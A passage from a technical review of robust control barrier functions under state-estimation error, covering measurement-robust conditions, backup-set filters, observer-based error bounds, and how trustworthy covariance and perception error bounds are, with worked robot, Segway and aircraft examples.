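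| With one set of constants for the whole safe set | 0.155 |
| With the same constants, tested at true states | 0.077 |

Most of the loss comes from using constants computed over the whole safe set, not from the sensor. L_f h has a slope of 4 at the edges of the set, but it is almost flat near the middle, where the difficult estimates are. Recalculating the constants locally recovers some of the tolerance, and Dean and colleagues' definition allows this because its penalty may vary with the measurement.

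A designer who raises ε by only 0.01 as a precaution could turn a working filter into one that sometimes has no permitted command. At ε = 0.15, the filter has a permitted command for every estimate. At ε = 0.16, it has none when the estimate's distance from zero is between about 0.12 and 0.16. At ε = 0.17, it has none for any estimate within 0.17 of zero.

A steeper α raises both limits, but it also makes the filter intervene later and brake harder. With α(h) = 10h, the limit rises to 0.91 for checking every state and to 0.35 for the MR-CBF.

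Uncertainty about the state can leave no input that is safe for every possible state, even when the filter adds no extra caution. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional linear system in which each component of the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5. No MR-CBF exists for their barrier function at that level of error, so they used a controller that finds an input safe for all possible states whenever there is one. From several starting points, the system still moved into a region where no such input exists. Even a small region of this kind can matter, because a controller that is safe at each moment may steer the system into it.

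They also proved that this can't happen to a system with a single, unlimited input if L_g h never changes sign in the safe set. The right direction to push is then always the same, and the machine can push hard enough to cover the worst case. The robot facing one wall is an example.

### A safe input that the condition rejects

Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give a case where the MR-CBF condition has no solution although a safe input exists. The system, which Nanayakkara and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, is

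ẋ = x(x² − 1.05²) + (1 − x²)u,

again with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. The estimate is x̂ = 1, right at the boundary, and the true state is between 0.95 and 1.05, so ε = 0.05.

At the estimate, L_g h is zero, so no input can improve the condition there. The drift alone gives a slack of 0.205. On the interval of possible states, L_f h has a Lipschitz constant of 4.63 and α∘h has one of 2.10. The required margin is therefore at least 0.05 × (4.63 + 2.10), or about 0.34, which exceeds the slack. A nonzero input increases the margin, so no input satisfies the condition. Taking the constants over the safe set alone, as the original theorem does, reduces the margin to 0.28, which is still too large.

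The input u = 2 nevertheless satisfies the ordinary barrier condition at every possible state:

| True state x | Slack with no input | L_g h(x) | Total with u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.459 | −0.185 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 1.05 | −0.103 | 0.215 | 0.328 |

The total rises steadily across the interval, so its lowest value is 0.088. In fact, any input between about 0.48 and 2.47 would do.

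Loose Lipschitz constants are only a small part of the problem here. The slack falls by 0.31 between x = 1 and x = 1.05, close to the 0.34 that the bound allows for. Most of the problem arises because the slack and the effect of the input change together, but the MR-CBF condition treats them as independent. At x = 1.05 the slack is negative but a positive input helps, while at x = 0.95 a positive input does harm but there is plenty of slack to absorb it. The condition has to allow for a state that combines the lowest slack with the least helpful input direction.

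Tan and colleagues show that better bounds on each quantity wouldn't fix this. Even if the designer knows the exact ranges of the slack and L_g h, no input works for every combination of the two, because the range of L_g h includes zero. If L_g h were zero where the slack was −0.103, no input could offset the negative slack. To find inputs like u = 2, a filter has to account for which values occur at the same state, as the optimisation method in their paper does.

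The excess caution in this example is even clearer if the machine is known to have started inside the safe set. Its true state is then between 0.95 and 1, where the drift is already pulling it inwards and the slack without any input is at least 0.205. Doing nothing would be safe, but the MR-CBF filter has no permitted command.

### Simulations that vary the error

Experiments rarely vary ε for an MR-CBF. Rober and colleagues measured how long each of their filters took to reach a goal at six error levels, but they didn't test an MR-CBF. Tan and colleagues simulated one on a double integrator, a system whose input is its acceleration. The barrier function was h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂, where x₁ is position and x₂ is speed. They ran the system from ten starting points around the centre of the safe set, where h = 1, and plotted the lowest value of h that it reached at each error level.

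A high minimum means the filter kept the system well away from the boundary. By this measure, the MR-CBF has been described as conservative even at small errors. The MR-CBF had no solution once the error in each component could exceed 0.1. The ordinary filter left the safe set at every nonzero error level, so some margin was necessary.

The feasibility threshold predicts this cutoff well. Over the safe set, the Lipschitz constants are about 2.24 for L_g h, 2.83 for L_f h and 2.45 for α∘h, which gives a largest tolerable ε of about 0.144. An error of 0.1 in both components is just within this limit, with a length of 0.141. Tan and colleagues' filter, which checks the possible states together, kept the system safe at every error level they tested, including those above 0.1. On this system, the MR-CBF therefore failed because of its bounding method, at errors for which safe inputs still existed.

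## What if the motors are too weak to satisfy the tightened condition?

Dean and colleagues derived their feasibility threshold without limiting the size of the inputs. Real motors have limits, and a robot near an obstacle may need to brake harder than it can. The robot approaching the wall never had this problem because its controller commanded its speed directly. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that commanding speed directly is much like assuming unlimited force, since only an infinite force can change a speed instantly.

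### Safe now, but unable to stop

Suppose the input u is the robot's acceleration instead, with a limit of 1 m/s² in either direction. The wall is still at 2 m. If the robot is at 1.8 m and moving at 1 m/s, then h = 2 − x is 0.2, so this state counts as safe. But the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 0.77 m/s. This h is also not much use to the filter, because its rate of change is −v, where v is the robot's speed, and u doesn't appear in that expression.

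Subtracting the stopping distance solves both problems. For a robot moving forward, the new function is

h = 2 − x − v²/2.

Here h is the gap that would remain if the robot braked fully from now on. Full braking keeps h constant, so a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 always has a permitted input that keeps it safe. Control theorists call the set of states with h ≥ 0 control invariant, meaning that some controller that respects the input limits can keep the robot in the set forever.

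Few machines have such a simple formula. The standard numerical method for finding the largest control invariant set is to solve a Hamilton–Jacobi equation over a grid of states. According to Chen and colleagues, this becomes impractical beyond four or five state variables, and a quadrotor model can have 16.

### Growing a small safe set into a larger one

The backup-set method avoids computing the whole set in advance. The designer supplies a fallback controller that respects the input limits, and a small backup set in which this controller can keep the machine. For the robot, the fallback is full braking, and the backup set contains the states in which it stands still in front of the wall. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* (2020) shows that a stabilising fallback controller is enough to build a filter, provided a computer can simulate the machine under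 that controller for a fixed time T.

The filter runs this simulation from the current state. If the predicted trajectory stays safe and reaches the backup set within T, the current state belongs to a larger set, which is also control invariant. With T = 1 s, this set for the robot contains only speeds up to 1 m/s, because it can't stop from a higher speed in time. A longer T never makes the set smaller.

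The machine normally follows the ordinary controller's command, which the filter changes as little as possible. To ensure that the fallback controller remains available afterwards, the filter applies the barrier condition to points along the predicted trajectory and a similar condition for the backup set to the trajectory's endpoint.

Chen and colleagues proved that this filter always has a solution in the larger set when given the true state. When the machine follows the fallback controller, it moves along the trajectory that the filter already predicted, so the predicted safety margins don't shrink. The fallback command therefore satisfies every constraint.

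The choice of fallback affects how cautious the filter is. In a lane-keeping example, a moderate fallback controller gave a noticeably smaller set than the Hamilton–Jacobi method. A more aggressive one that also slowed the car to a stop gave almost the same set as Hamilton–Jacobi. The filter is slower than an ordinary one because it has many constraints. For the 16-variable quadrotor, each update took about 5 ms to simulate the fallback and 28 ms to solve the program.

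### Adding the error margin

Cosner and colleagues combined backup sets with the measurement-robust condition. Write h̄_τ(x) for the value of h that the machine would reach after following the fallback controller for τ seconds from state x. The filter requires

L_f h̄_τ(x̂) + L_g h̄_τ(x̂)u − (a_τ + b_τ‖u‖) ≥ −α(h̄_τ(x̂) − μ)

at several values of τ between 0 and T. The penalties a_τ and b_τ are the usual products of ε and Lipschitz constants, worked out separately for each h̄_τ. They can be larger for later points, since a small error in the present state may grow along the trajectory. The number μ covers the gaps between the points the filter checks. It is at least half the time between checks, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of h and the greatest speed at which the state can move under the fallback. A matching condition, without μ, applies to the backup set at time T.

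If the filter's commands always satisfy these constraints, the true state stays in the larger set. But the theorem assumes that some input satisfies them at every state in that set, and it places no limit on the input's size. The proof that the fallback command always works doesn't carry over, because the fallback only stops the predicted margins from shrinking, while the tightened constraints can require them to grow.

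This can happen to the robot at the wall. Suppose it knows its speed exactly, but its position estimate can be wrong by 0.4 m. With α(h) = h, the constraint for the point where it comes to rest is

−v − vu − 0.4 ≥ −(2 − x̂ − v²/2).

At 1.4 m and 1 m/s, full braking would stop the robot safely at 1.9 m. But even with an exact estimate, the constraint requires braking at 1.3 m/s², and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². The filter therefore has no permitted command, although the fallback would work. This kind of situation can arise during an ordinary run if the estimate is at first 0.4 m short, which lets the robot come close to the wall, and then becomes accurate.

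Cosner and colleagues suggest adding a slack variable to keep the optimization program solvable, but this weakens the safety guarantee. They leave feasibility for general systems to future work.

### The Segway test

A Segway is a good test for this method because it has to lean back to slow down, and to lean back it must first drive its wheels forward, towards the obstacle.

The fallback in Cosner and colleagues' test was a balancing controller, and the backup set was an estimate of the states from which this controller could bring the Segway upright. The set moved with the Segway but couldn't extend past the safety boundary at 2 m. The filter simulated the fallback for T = 1 s in 5 ms steps and turned the predicted trajectory into four barrier functions. It could command at most 20 Nm of motor torque in either direction.

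A stereo tracking camera estimated the position. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor measured the speed, pitch angle and pitch rate accurately enough that the team applied the margin only to position. They compared the sensors with a motion-capture system, which served as ground truth, and chose ε = 0.4 m as an upper bound on the position error. They had no motion capture outdoors, so they used the wheel encoders' position as ground truth there because it had closely matched motion capture over short trials.

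They then drove the Segway towards the boundary at 1 m/s, its maximum speed. It crossed the boundary at 6.7 seconds without the margin, but both its true and estimated positions stayed inside when the margin was added.

The test shows that the margin can keep a real machine safe where the ordinary filter fails, and that a small onboard computer can run the robust version fast enough (250 times a second) to control an unstable machine. It gives much less evidence about reliability, because the team reports a single scenario, with one speed and one direction of approach. We can't tell how often the camera's error would exceed 0.4 m elsewhere. We also can't tell whether 20 Nm is enough torque throughout the safe set, since the Segway visited only a small part of it.

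### Following the error along the fallback trajectory

In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk and colleagues aim to guarantee that a safe command exists despite both input limits and estimation error. They criticise the 2021 method for ignoring how uncertainty about the state affects predictions of future states. This is only partly fair, because the Lipschitz constants of h̄_τ do measure how an error in the starting state changes the prediction. But they don't account for the fallback controller also having to run on estimates, so the machine might not follow the predicted trajectory even if the filter had the exact starting state.

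The new method first simulates the trajectory that the estimate would follow under the fallback controller if no more measurements arrived. It then surrounds this trajectory with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. If ε(t) is the error bound at the present time t, the tube's radius τ seconds ahead is

r(τ) = ε(t)·e^((𝔏_f + 𝔏_g ū)τ),

where ū is the largest command the fallback controller can give. The radius grows exponentially because the rate at which two trajectories separate can be proportional to the distance between them.

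Linear systems, with ẋ = Ax + Bu, have a tighter bound. Both trajectories receive the same commands, so the effect of the input cancels out and the radius is ε(t)‖e^(Aτ)‖. For example, the state of a double integrator is its position and speed. With an error bound of 0.2, the general formula gives a radius of 1.48 after 2 seconds, while the linear formula gives 0.48. If the safe set extends 2 units to either side of the centre, the radius from the general formula would take up most of that space.

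The filter requires the whole tube to stay in the safe set and its far end to lie inside the backup set. It enforces this by checking that h at each predicted state is at least as large as the biggest possible drop in h within the tube. The estimates that pass this test form a tightened set.

van Wijk and colleagues proved two things about the tightened set. If the estimate starts in it, some controller that respects the input limits keeps the true state safe from then on. And any locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies the tightened barrier conditions keeps the estimate in the set, and therefore keeps the true state safe. These conditions also allow for the estimator's corrections as new measurements arrive.

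The filter's optimization problem can still have no solution, because the tightened set isn't necessarily control invariant. When this happens, the machine switches to the fallback controller. This is much better than adding slack, because the designer has already shown that the fallback is safe.

The proof for the tube described above assumes the machine follows the fallback commands it has already computed and ignores new measurements until time T. But the paper's switching rule runs the fallback controller on live estimates. A second, "closed-loop" tube covers this case by adding an allowance for how far future measurements could move the estimate away from the prediction. It works best when the fallback controller makes neighbouring trajectories converge, which limits the tube's growth.

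### How much error a weak motor can tolerate

van Wijk and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, both with the first kind of tube. In one, a double integrator had to stay within 2 units of the centre with its acceleration limited to 2. The ordinary controller pushed it back and forth as hard as the limit allowed. The initial error bound was 0.2 and the measurement noise was at most 0.02. As measurements accumulated, the error bound fell, and their formula puts its final value at about 0.04. The tube's radius 2 seconds ahead therefore shrank from 0.48 to about 0.10, which let the filter become less cautious. The true state stayed safe throughout. For simplicity, the simulation left out some terms for how quickly the margin at the backup set changes, so it didn't enforce quite the same condition as the theorem.

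The other simulation was of a spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 0.1 rad/s, with a torque limit of 0.03 Nm about each axis. The initial error bound was 0.02 rad/s, a fifth of the permitted rotation rate. A backup filter that treated the estimate as the true state let the spacecraft exceed the rotation limit, and the new filter did not. The tube hardly mattered here because, at such slow rotation rates, its radius grows by only about 11% over the 3-second prediction. The filter's program had a solution throughout both simulations, so neither tested the switch to the fallback.

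Input limits and estimation error place conflicting demands on the spacecraft's fallback controller, which slows the rotation with a torque proportional to the estimated rate. The proportionality constant, or gain, must be high enough to keep the spacecraft in the backup set despite estimation error, but low enough to keep the torque within its limit. With an error bound of 0.01 rad/s inside the backup set, the paper's formulas allow gains between about 0.10 and 0.27 per second, and the simulation used a value at the top of this range. If the error bound were above about 0.017 rad/s, no gain would meet both requirements for this backup set. Widening the range would require stronger motors or a better estimator.

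The simulation also assumes an error bound that falls to 0.003 rad/s. The stated noise limit doesn't justify this, because it allows the gyroscope to be wrong by up to 0.01 rad/s. If the gyroscope were always wrong by that much in the same direction, the estimate would eventually be wrong by about as much, and the tube would be too narrow.

### What each method assumes

| | Cosner and colleagues (2021) | van Wijk and colleagues (2026) |
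|---|---|---|
| Input limits | Not in the theorem | In the theorem |
| If no command satisfies the tightened conditions | The theorem assumes this never happens | The fallback controller takes over |
| Estimation error | A fixed function of the state, with a known bound | Can vary over time, with a known bound |
| Fallback controller | Holds the backup set when it knows the true state | Holds the backup set despite estimation error |
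| Model of the machine | Exact | Exact |
| Tests | Segway, in simulation and on hardware | Two simulations |

The 2026 method gives the stronger guarantee but takes more design work, because the designer has to find a fallback controller that works on estimates. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) says that even with perfect sensing, the main difficulty in using backup sets is finding a valid fallback controller and backup set, and it offers a way to construct them for vehicles with limited braking.

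Both methods also need an exact model, because they predict where the fallback controller would take the machine. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) allows for unknown disturbances by bounding how far they could push the machine off its predicted trajectory. Daş and van Wijk do the same for unknown parameters, with a bound that tightens as the parameter estimates improve. These two approaches assume that the filter has access to the true state.

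## Can an observer supply the error bound?

An observer runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and keeps correcting the model with measurements. Designers usually prove that their observer's error shrinks over time, and such a proof can supply the error bound that the measurement-robust condition needs. The bound can also cover quantities that no sensor measures, such as speed, because the observer doesn't have to work out the whole state from one measurement.

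### From a convergence proof to a bound

Take the robot approaching the wall again, and let something the model leaves out, perhaps a sloping floor, add a velocity d to the commanded one, so that ẋ = u + d. A sensor reads y = x + v, where v is noise. A simple observer updates its estimate at the rate

u + 2(y − x̂).

The first term copies the model, and the second pulls the estimate towards the measurement. Subtracting the robot's own motion gives the motion of the error, ė = −2e + 2v − d. With no noise or push, the error decays as e^(−2t). If the noise never exceeds 3 cm and the push never exceeds 4 cm/s, together they contribute at most 0.03 + 0.04/2 = 0.05 m. An initial error of up to 1 m therefore gives the bound

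M(t) = e^(−2t) + 0.05,

which is 1.05 m at the start, about 0.19 m after one second and 0.07 m after two.

This case is unusually simple because the sensor measures the only state there is. When an observer has to infer speed from position readings, a fast correction can make the speed estimate worse before it gets better. The proof allows for this by multiplying the initial error by a constant. Agrawal and Panagou simulated an observer of this kind for a double integrator, and their formula gives these values:

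| Decay rate (per second) | Bound at the start, as a multiple of the initial error | Time until the bound falls back to the initial error (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 0.46 |

A faster observer needs a wider margin at the start, and the machine may not have room for it.

### A margin that moves

Since h can't differ between the estimate and the true state by more than 𝔏_h M(t), the machine is safe as long as

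H = h(x̂) − 𝔏_h M(t) ≥ 0.

To keep H from going negative, the filter applies the barrier condition to H instead of h. The rate of change of H includes the rate of change of M, so the condition becomes

(rate of change of h(x̂)) ≥ −α(h(x̂) − 𝔏_h M) + 𝔏_h Ṁ.

While the bound shrinks, Ṁ is negative and makes the condition easier to meet, so leaving Ṁ out would be safe but too cautious. Leaving it out is dangerous if the bound grows. Suppose the robot loses its position sensor, so that the push makes M grow by 4 cm/s. With α(h) = h, a filter without the Ṁ term would not back the robot away until H turned negative. Starting from H = 0, the robot could be about 2.5 cm past the wall after one second, and the overshoot could eventually approach 4 cm. With the term, the filter makes the robot back away at 4 cm/s from the start, which keeps H at zero.

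The estimate also moves when the observer corrects it, so the filter has to count the correction. For the robot at the wall, with α(h) = h, the rule is

u ≤ 2 − x̂ − M − Ṁ − 2(y − x̂).

If the estimate starts at 0 m but the robot is at 1 m, and the sensor reads exactly 1 m, this filter allows 0.95 m/s. A filter given the true position would allow 1 m/s.

This condition needs only one Lipschitz constant, 𝔏_h, where the measurement-robust condition needs three. It constrains the motion of the estimate, whose equation the designer knows, so it has no penalty on ‖u‖ and the filter stays a quadratic program. When the robot is 1 m from the pillar with a constant error bound of 0.4 m, and the measurements agree with the estimate, it may approach at up to 0.6 m/s and move sideways at any speed. The MR-CBF limits it to 0.43 m/s toward the pillar and 1.5 m/s sideways. For the small system ẋ = x + u,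 the new condition can handle any constant error bound below 0.5, compared with a maximum of 0.155 for the MR-CBF.

A designer can also replace ε with M(t) in the measurement-robust condition. This requires no Ṁ term, because the condition already covers the true state at each moment.

*Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (Wang and Xu, 2021) uses the same moving margin. It works with any observer that has a known M(t), including interval observers, which compute upper and lower bounds on the state as the machine runs. But the filter treats part of the estimate's motion as an unknown function of time and fits a sum of sine waves to it, so the designer must know bounds on the wave coefficients and on the remaining fitting error. Nanayakkara and colleagues add that the fit covers only a finite time, so a long run needs either many coefficients or periodic resets.

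### Agrawal and Panagou's two methods

Agrawal and Panagou allow for disturbances in both the dynamics and the measurements, as long as the designer knows how large each can get. They give one method for each of two classes of observer.

An input-to-state stable observer has an error bound with a decaying part that depends on the initial error and a constant part that depends on the disturbances. The moving margin above applies to these observers. The guarantee requires the initial error to be within the assumed limit and the estimate to start far enough inside the safe set that H ≥ 0.

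A bounded-error observer provides only a set that contains the true state at each moment. The set can be a box, an ellipsoid or some other shape, and it may grow as well as shrink. The filter must find one input that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the set, after subtracting an allowance for the worst disturbance. To make this computable, the designer finds a lower limit a on everything that doesn't depend on the input, and limits b⁻ and b⁺ on each component of L_g h. The filter then requires

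a + Σ min(b⁻u, b⁺u) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the components of the input.

Their proof for this filter assumes that b⁻ and b⁺ always have the same sign, so it is always clear which direction of each input helps. This assumption holds for the robot facing a wall but fails somewhere around a round pillar, because when the robot is almost level with the pillar's centre, the estimation error leaves it unclear whether moving left or right would take the robot further away. Agrawal and Panagou report that, in their limited experience, estimation errors were small enough for the assumption to hold, and they plan to relax the assumption. Both filters also assume unlimited inputs.

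They tested the methods in three settings:

- The double integrator had no disturbances, and its sensor measured only position. The ordinary filter still violated the safety limit, while both new methods respected it. Which of the two was less cautious depended on the starting point and on how fast the observer converged.
- A simulated quadrotor, moving in a vertical plane, had to fly around a circular obstacle. Its sensors measured position to within 5 cm and pitch to within 5°, and unmodelled forces accelerated it by up to 2 m/s². It hit the obstacle with the ordinary filter and avoided it with the bounded-error method.
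- A real Crazyflie quadrotor flew a figure of eight that crossed a physical barrier. With the ordinary filter it slowed down near the barrier but still crashed. With the bounded-error method it stayed clear.

### Leaving the margin out

If the observer converges fast enough, the filter may not need M. With α(h) = kh, Agrawal and Panagou show that the margin drops out of the condition when Ṁ ≤ −kM, meaning that the bound shrinks at least as fast as the machine may approach the boundary. The estimate still has to start with H ≥ 0. For the robot at the wall, k = 1 and the inequality holds for the first 1.5 seconds. After that, the 5 cm floor, which never shrinks, makes up too much of the bound. The margin can therefore be left out indefinitely only if there is no noise or disturbance.

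Menner, Hussain and Lavretsky (2026), in *Output Feedback Control of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Operational Constraints*, build an aircraft controller for Boeing on this idea. They choose a barrier rate below the decay rate of the slowest part of the observer's error. The filter uses the estimate with no margin for that error. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only after an initial period in which the error decays, or from the start if the initial error is small enough.

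The researchers simulated an aircraft with no sensor for its angle of attack, which had to stay within 5° of zero. The true angle started at −4° and the estimate at 0°. The slowest part of the estimation error decayed at about 3 per second. With the barrier rate set to 1.5, the angle stayed within its limits. When they added a gust, the guarantee no longer applied. They advise engineers to set the enforced limits well inside the aircraft's physical ones.

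### Estimating only what the filter needs

For a linear system with a linear safety limit, the barrier condition has the form z + Du + b ≥ 0, where D and b are known constants and z is a weighted sum of the states. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026) estimate z directly in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*. An observer for such a sum, called a functional observer, can exist even when the measurements don't determine the full state.

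Their error bound has only one side. If the estimate ẑ never exceeds z by more than ρ(t), the filter can require

ẑ + Du + b ≥ ρ(t),

and the true condition follows. An estimate that is too low needs no limit, because it only makes the filter more cautious. The robot at the wall likewise only stopped early when its estimate was wrong in the safe direction.

A one-sided bound requires less knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily give a smaller margin. The paper computes ρ(t) from an ellipsoid of possible initial errors that is symmetric about zero, so the same ρ(t) also bounds errors in the harmless direction. A designer would gain more from a one-sided bound if the sensor were known to err mostly on the safe side.

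The weights in z depend on how the designer tunes the barrier. An aileron affects an aircraft's sideslip angle only after two differentiations, so the barrier condition has two rates, a₁ and a₂:

ḧ + (a₁ + a₂)ḣ + a₁a₂h ≥ 0.

In the paper's aircraft example, the sensors cannot detect one pattern of motion, which decays at a rate of 1.39 per second. With rates of 2 and 4, this hidden motion affects z, and no functional observer of the type studied can guarantee that its error decays faster than that. With rates of 1.39 and 4, the hidden motion cancels out of z because its contribution to ḣ is exactly −1.39 times its contribution to h, so the filter can compute z from the current measurements alone. In simulation, both designs kept sideslip within 0.25°, while the pilot's command alone would have produced 1.45°.

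This cancellation depends on an exact model, and the analysis leaves out sensor noise. With the second design, any noise would enter ẑ directly, magnified up to about five times. The guarantee also requires the aircraft to start in a suitable set of states, and the sensors can't fully confirm that it does because they don't measure the hidden motion.

### Is the bound really known?

M(t) is only as reliable as the initial error, noise limit, disturbance limit and model used to compute it. The effect of a mistake about the initial error fades with time. If the robot's estimate starts 2 m off instead of the assumed 1 m, the bound is too small by up to 14 cm after one second and 2 cm after two. Mistakes about the noise or disturbance limits have a lasting effect. If the push can reach 20 cm/s instead of the assumed 4 cm/s, the floor is 13 cm instead of 5 cm.

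Sensor bias is the hardest case. If the position sensor always reads 0.4 m short, as in the original wall example, the observer converges to an estimate that is also 0.4 m short. To cover this, the designer has to assume a sensor noise limit of at least 0.4 m, and M(t) then settles no lower than ε, the assumed bound on estimation error that the observer was supposed to replace.

Using an observer can still be worthwhile, because an engineer may find it easier to bound a sensor's noise or the strength of the wind than the total error in an estimated speed. But published guarantees often leave out at least one of the four sources of error. Mousavi and colleagues assume no noise or disturbance, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* allows for noise but not disturbances in the dynamics. In the Crazyflie experiment, Agrawal and Panagou estimated the size of the disturbances from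 data recorded while the quadrotor hovered, but the forces on it could be larger in a fast figure of eight.

### When nothing corrects the estimate

Odometry estimates position by adding up small movements, measured from wheel rotation or by comparing camera images. Each step adds error, which remains until the robot recognises a place or receives an outside position fix. With a drift of 2% of distance travelled, the bound grows by 2 m for every 100 m, so a robot that relied on a remembered wall position would soon have to keep several metres away from that position.

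Agrawal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift*, bound the error that movement can add between camera frames instead of the total error. Their robot keeps a map of free space relative to itself and shrinks each free region at every frame by the latest bound. A region that shrinks to nothing becomes unknown until the camera sees it again. They shrink free space instead of enlarging obstacles because growing obstacles could eventually fill the whole map.

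In simulated rooms with drift of 1–3%, ordinary maps marked between 7% and 62% of obstacle surface points as free. The shrinking maps marked at most 2.4% as free, and usually far less. They could still mark some points wrongly because the error limit for each step came from a covariance, and the actual error can exceed such a limit.

### Why a covariance isn't a hard bound

A Kalman filter is an observer that uses assumed noise statistics to set its corrections. It also computes a covariance, which describes the expected spread of its errors. Engineers often draw an ellipsoid from the covariance and treat it as the set of possible states.

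Under the usual assumption of Gaussian noise, every finite ellipsoid leaves out some errors. In the Crazyflie experiment, Agrawal and Panagou assumed that the true state always lay within the filter's 99.8% confidence interval. If errors were independent and the filter ran 100 times a second, the true state would fall outside that interval about once every five seconds. Real errors persist from one update to the next, so the state would leave the interval less often but stay outside longer. The size of the ellipsoid is also easy to get wrong. Agrawal, Kim and colleagues scale the covariance by a factor κ and state that κ = 2 covers 97% of errors in three dimensions, but by their own formula it covers about 43%, and 97% requires a κ of about 9.

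Some methods allow for the chance that the estimation error exceeds its bound, and guarantee safety only with some probability. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) bounds the probability that a system stays safe for a finite time. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee for linear systems with Gaussian noise and a Kalman filter.

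Even these probabilities depend on the covariance being right. The standard check compares the squared error with the reported covariance, and the ratio should average the number of states. In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a drone tracker with four states averaged 23.29, so its typical errors were about 2.4 times as large as it reported. An interval of three reported standard deviations would cover only about 1.2 actual standard deviations. Retuning the noise settings couldn't fix this, because the filter's two-dimensional, constant-velocity model didn't fit the drone's motion. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) found much worse cases at low sensor noise, where an established filter scored between 1,300 and 4,100 on a scale where the ratio should be 1.

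*Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (2025) shows that the covariance can miss a constant bias, which the paper treats separately from a covariance of the wrong size. In a linear Kalman filter, the covariance depends only on the model and the assumed noise, not on the actual readings. If a sensor always reads 40 cm short, the filter could report an uncertainty of a few centimetres for as long as the robot runs.

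## Where do bounds for cameras and learned perception come from?

An observer's error bound comes from a model of the machine and limits on its sensor noise. Cameras are harder because nobody can write down the equation that turns a robot's position into an image, or derive how wrong a neural network will be about an image it has never seen. Many papers on robust filters therefore take the bound as given. Rober and colleagues, for example, assume one and suggest that it could come from the estimator's known properties or from verification tools.

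In practice, engineers can get a bound on perception error in four ways:

| Source of the bound | What it certifies | For which inputs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error seen in calibration | Nothing beyond the errors already measured | The calibration images | New images are no harder than these |
| Density of training data | The size of the error, with high probability | Images from states with enough training data nearby | Similar images come from similar states, at a known rate |
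| Conformal prediction | How often the error stays within the bound | New images or runs that are statistically like the calibration data | The controller and surroundings don't change the errors |
| Network verification | How far the network's output can move | Every image within a set distance of the one received | The network's error on unaltered images is already known |

### The largest error in calibration

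The simplest method is to compare the estimates with measurements from a more accurate instrument and use the largest difference as the bound. Cosner and colleagues chose the 0.4 m bound for their Segway's camera by comparing its estimates with motion capture. But if the largest error in 160 test images is 0.2 m, the next image could still produce an error of 0.3 m.

If all the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one is as likely as any of the 160 calibration errors to be the largest, so the chance that it exceeds their maximum is at most 1 in 161. For a camera that takes 15 images a second, this could mean an error above the bound about every 11 seconds, and the calibration data don't limit how large that error can be.

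A small average error is even less reassuring. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) describes an unstable system whose position estimate is exact throughout an interval except at one point, where it is zero. Dean and Recht choose a sequence of targets inside the interval that takes the system through this point. The wrong estimate there makes the controller push the system out of the interval. Outside the interval the estimate is always zero, and the system never recovers. The average error over the interval is zero, and a test at randomly chosen positions would almost certainly miss the bad point.

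An isolated bad point like this can't occur if the estimate changes smoothly with the machine's position. A designer who knows the error at one position can then bound the error at nearby positions, and can get a bound for the whole safe set from how closely the training data cover it.

### How much data does each state need?

A simple way to learn position from images is to find the training images that look most like the current one and average their recorded positions. Dean and colleagues base their error bound on this method:

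‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√N(x).

Here N(x) is the number of training states within a distance γ of the true state x. The first term accounts for the distance between these neighbours and x. L combines two Lipschitz constants, one for how quickly the image changes with the state and one for how quickly the state can change with the image. The second term accounts for noise in the recorded positions and shrinks as the method averages more of them. A larger γ includes more neighbours, but the added ones are farther from x.

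To turn this into a rule for collecting data, Dean and colleagues combine it with their feasibility threshold. Write θ(x) for the value of that threshold at the true state x. To be sure that the filter always has a permitted command, the designer needs an error bound below half this value, θ(x)/2, throughout the safe set. Substituting the data-density bound and solving for N(x) gives

N(x) > 4σ²/(θ(x) − 2Lγ)²,

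as long as θ(x) is greater than 2Lγ. With σ = 0.5 and Lγ = 0.1, a state where θ is 0.8 needs 3 training samples nearby. A state where θ is 0.4 needs 26. If θ is 0.2 or less, no amount of data is enough at this value of γ, and the designer has to use closer neighbours.

The rule therefore requires more data where the filter has less room for error, which isn't necessarily near the boundary of the safe set. For the system ẋ = x + u with h = 1 − x², the filter has less room for error near the middle. With σ = 0.5 and Lγ = 0.05, the rule requires only 2 samples near each edge of the safe set but 335 near |x| = 0.155.

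Dean and colleagues' rule treats the error bound as certain at every state, but the regression result behind it is weaker. That result applies to a single image chosen in advance and holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses the failure probability δ. A robot sees thousands of images in a run, and the result doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for all of them at once. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that extending the result to a whole region of states is difficult.

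Dean and Recht prove a bound that covers every image from a region at once, for machines with known linear dynamics. It holds only with probability 1 − δ, and the machine has to stay inside the region. The proof also requires training data spread evenly over the region, which they collect by repeatedly resetting the machine and driving it to a random target.

This stronger result takes a lot of data. If p quantities determine what the camera sees, halving the error bound takes about 2^(p+4) times as many samples, ignoring logarithms. That is 64 times as many for a Segway's position and pitch angle (p = 2), and 1,024 times as many for a drone's full position and orientation (p = 6). The designer also needs to know how quickly the state can change with the image, which Dean and Recht say is difficult to measure.

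### The simulated Segway test

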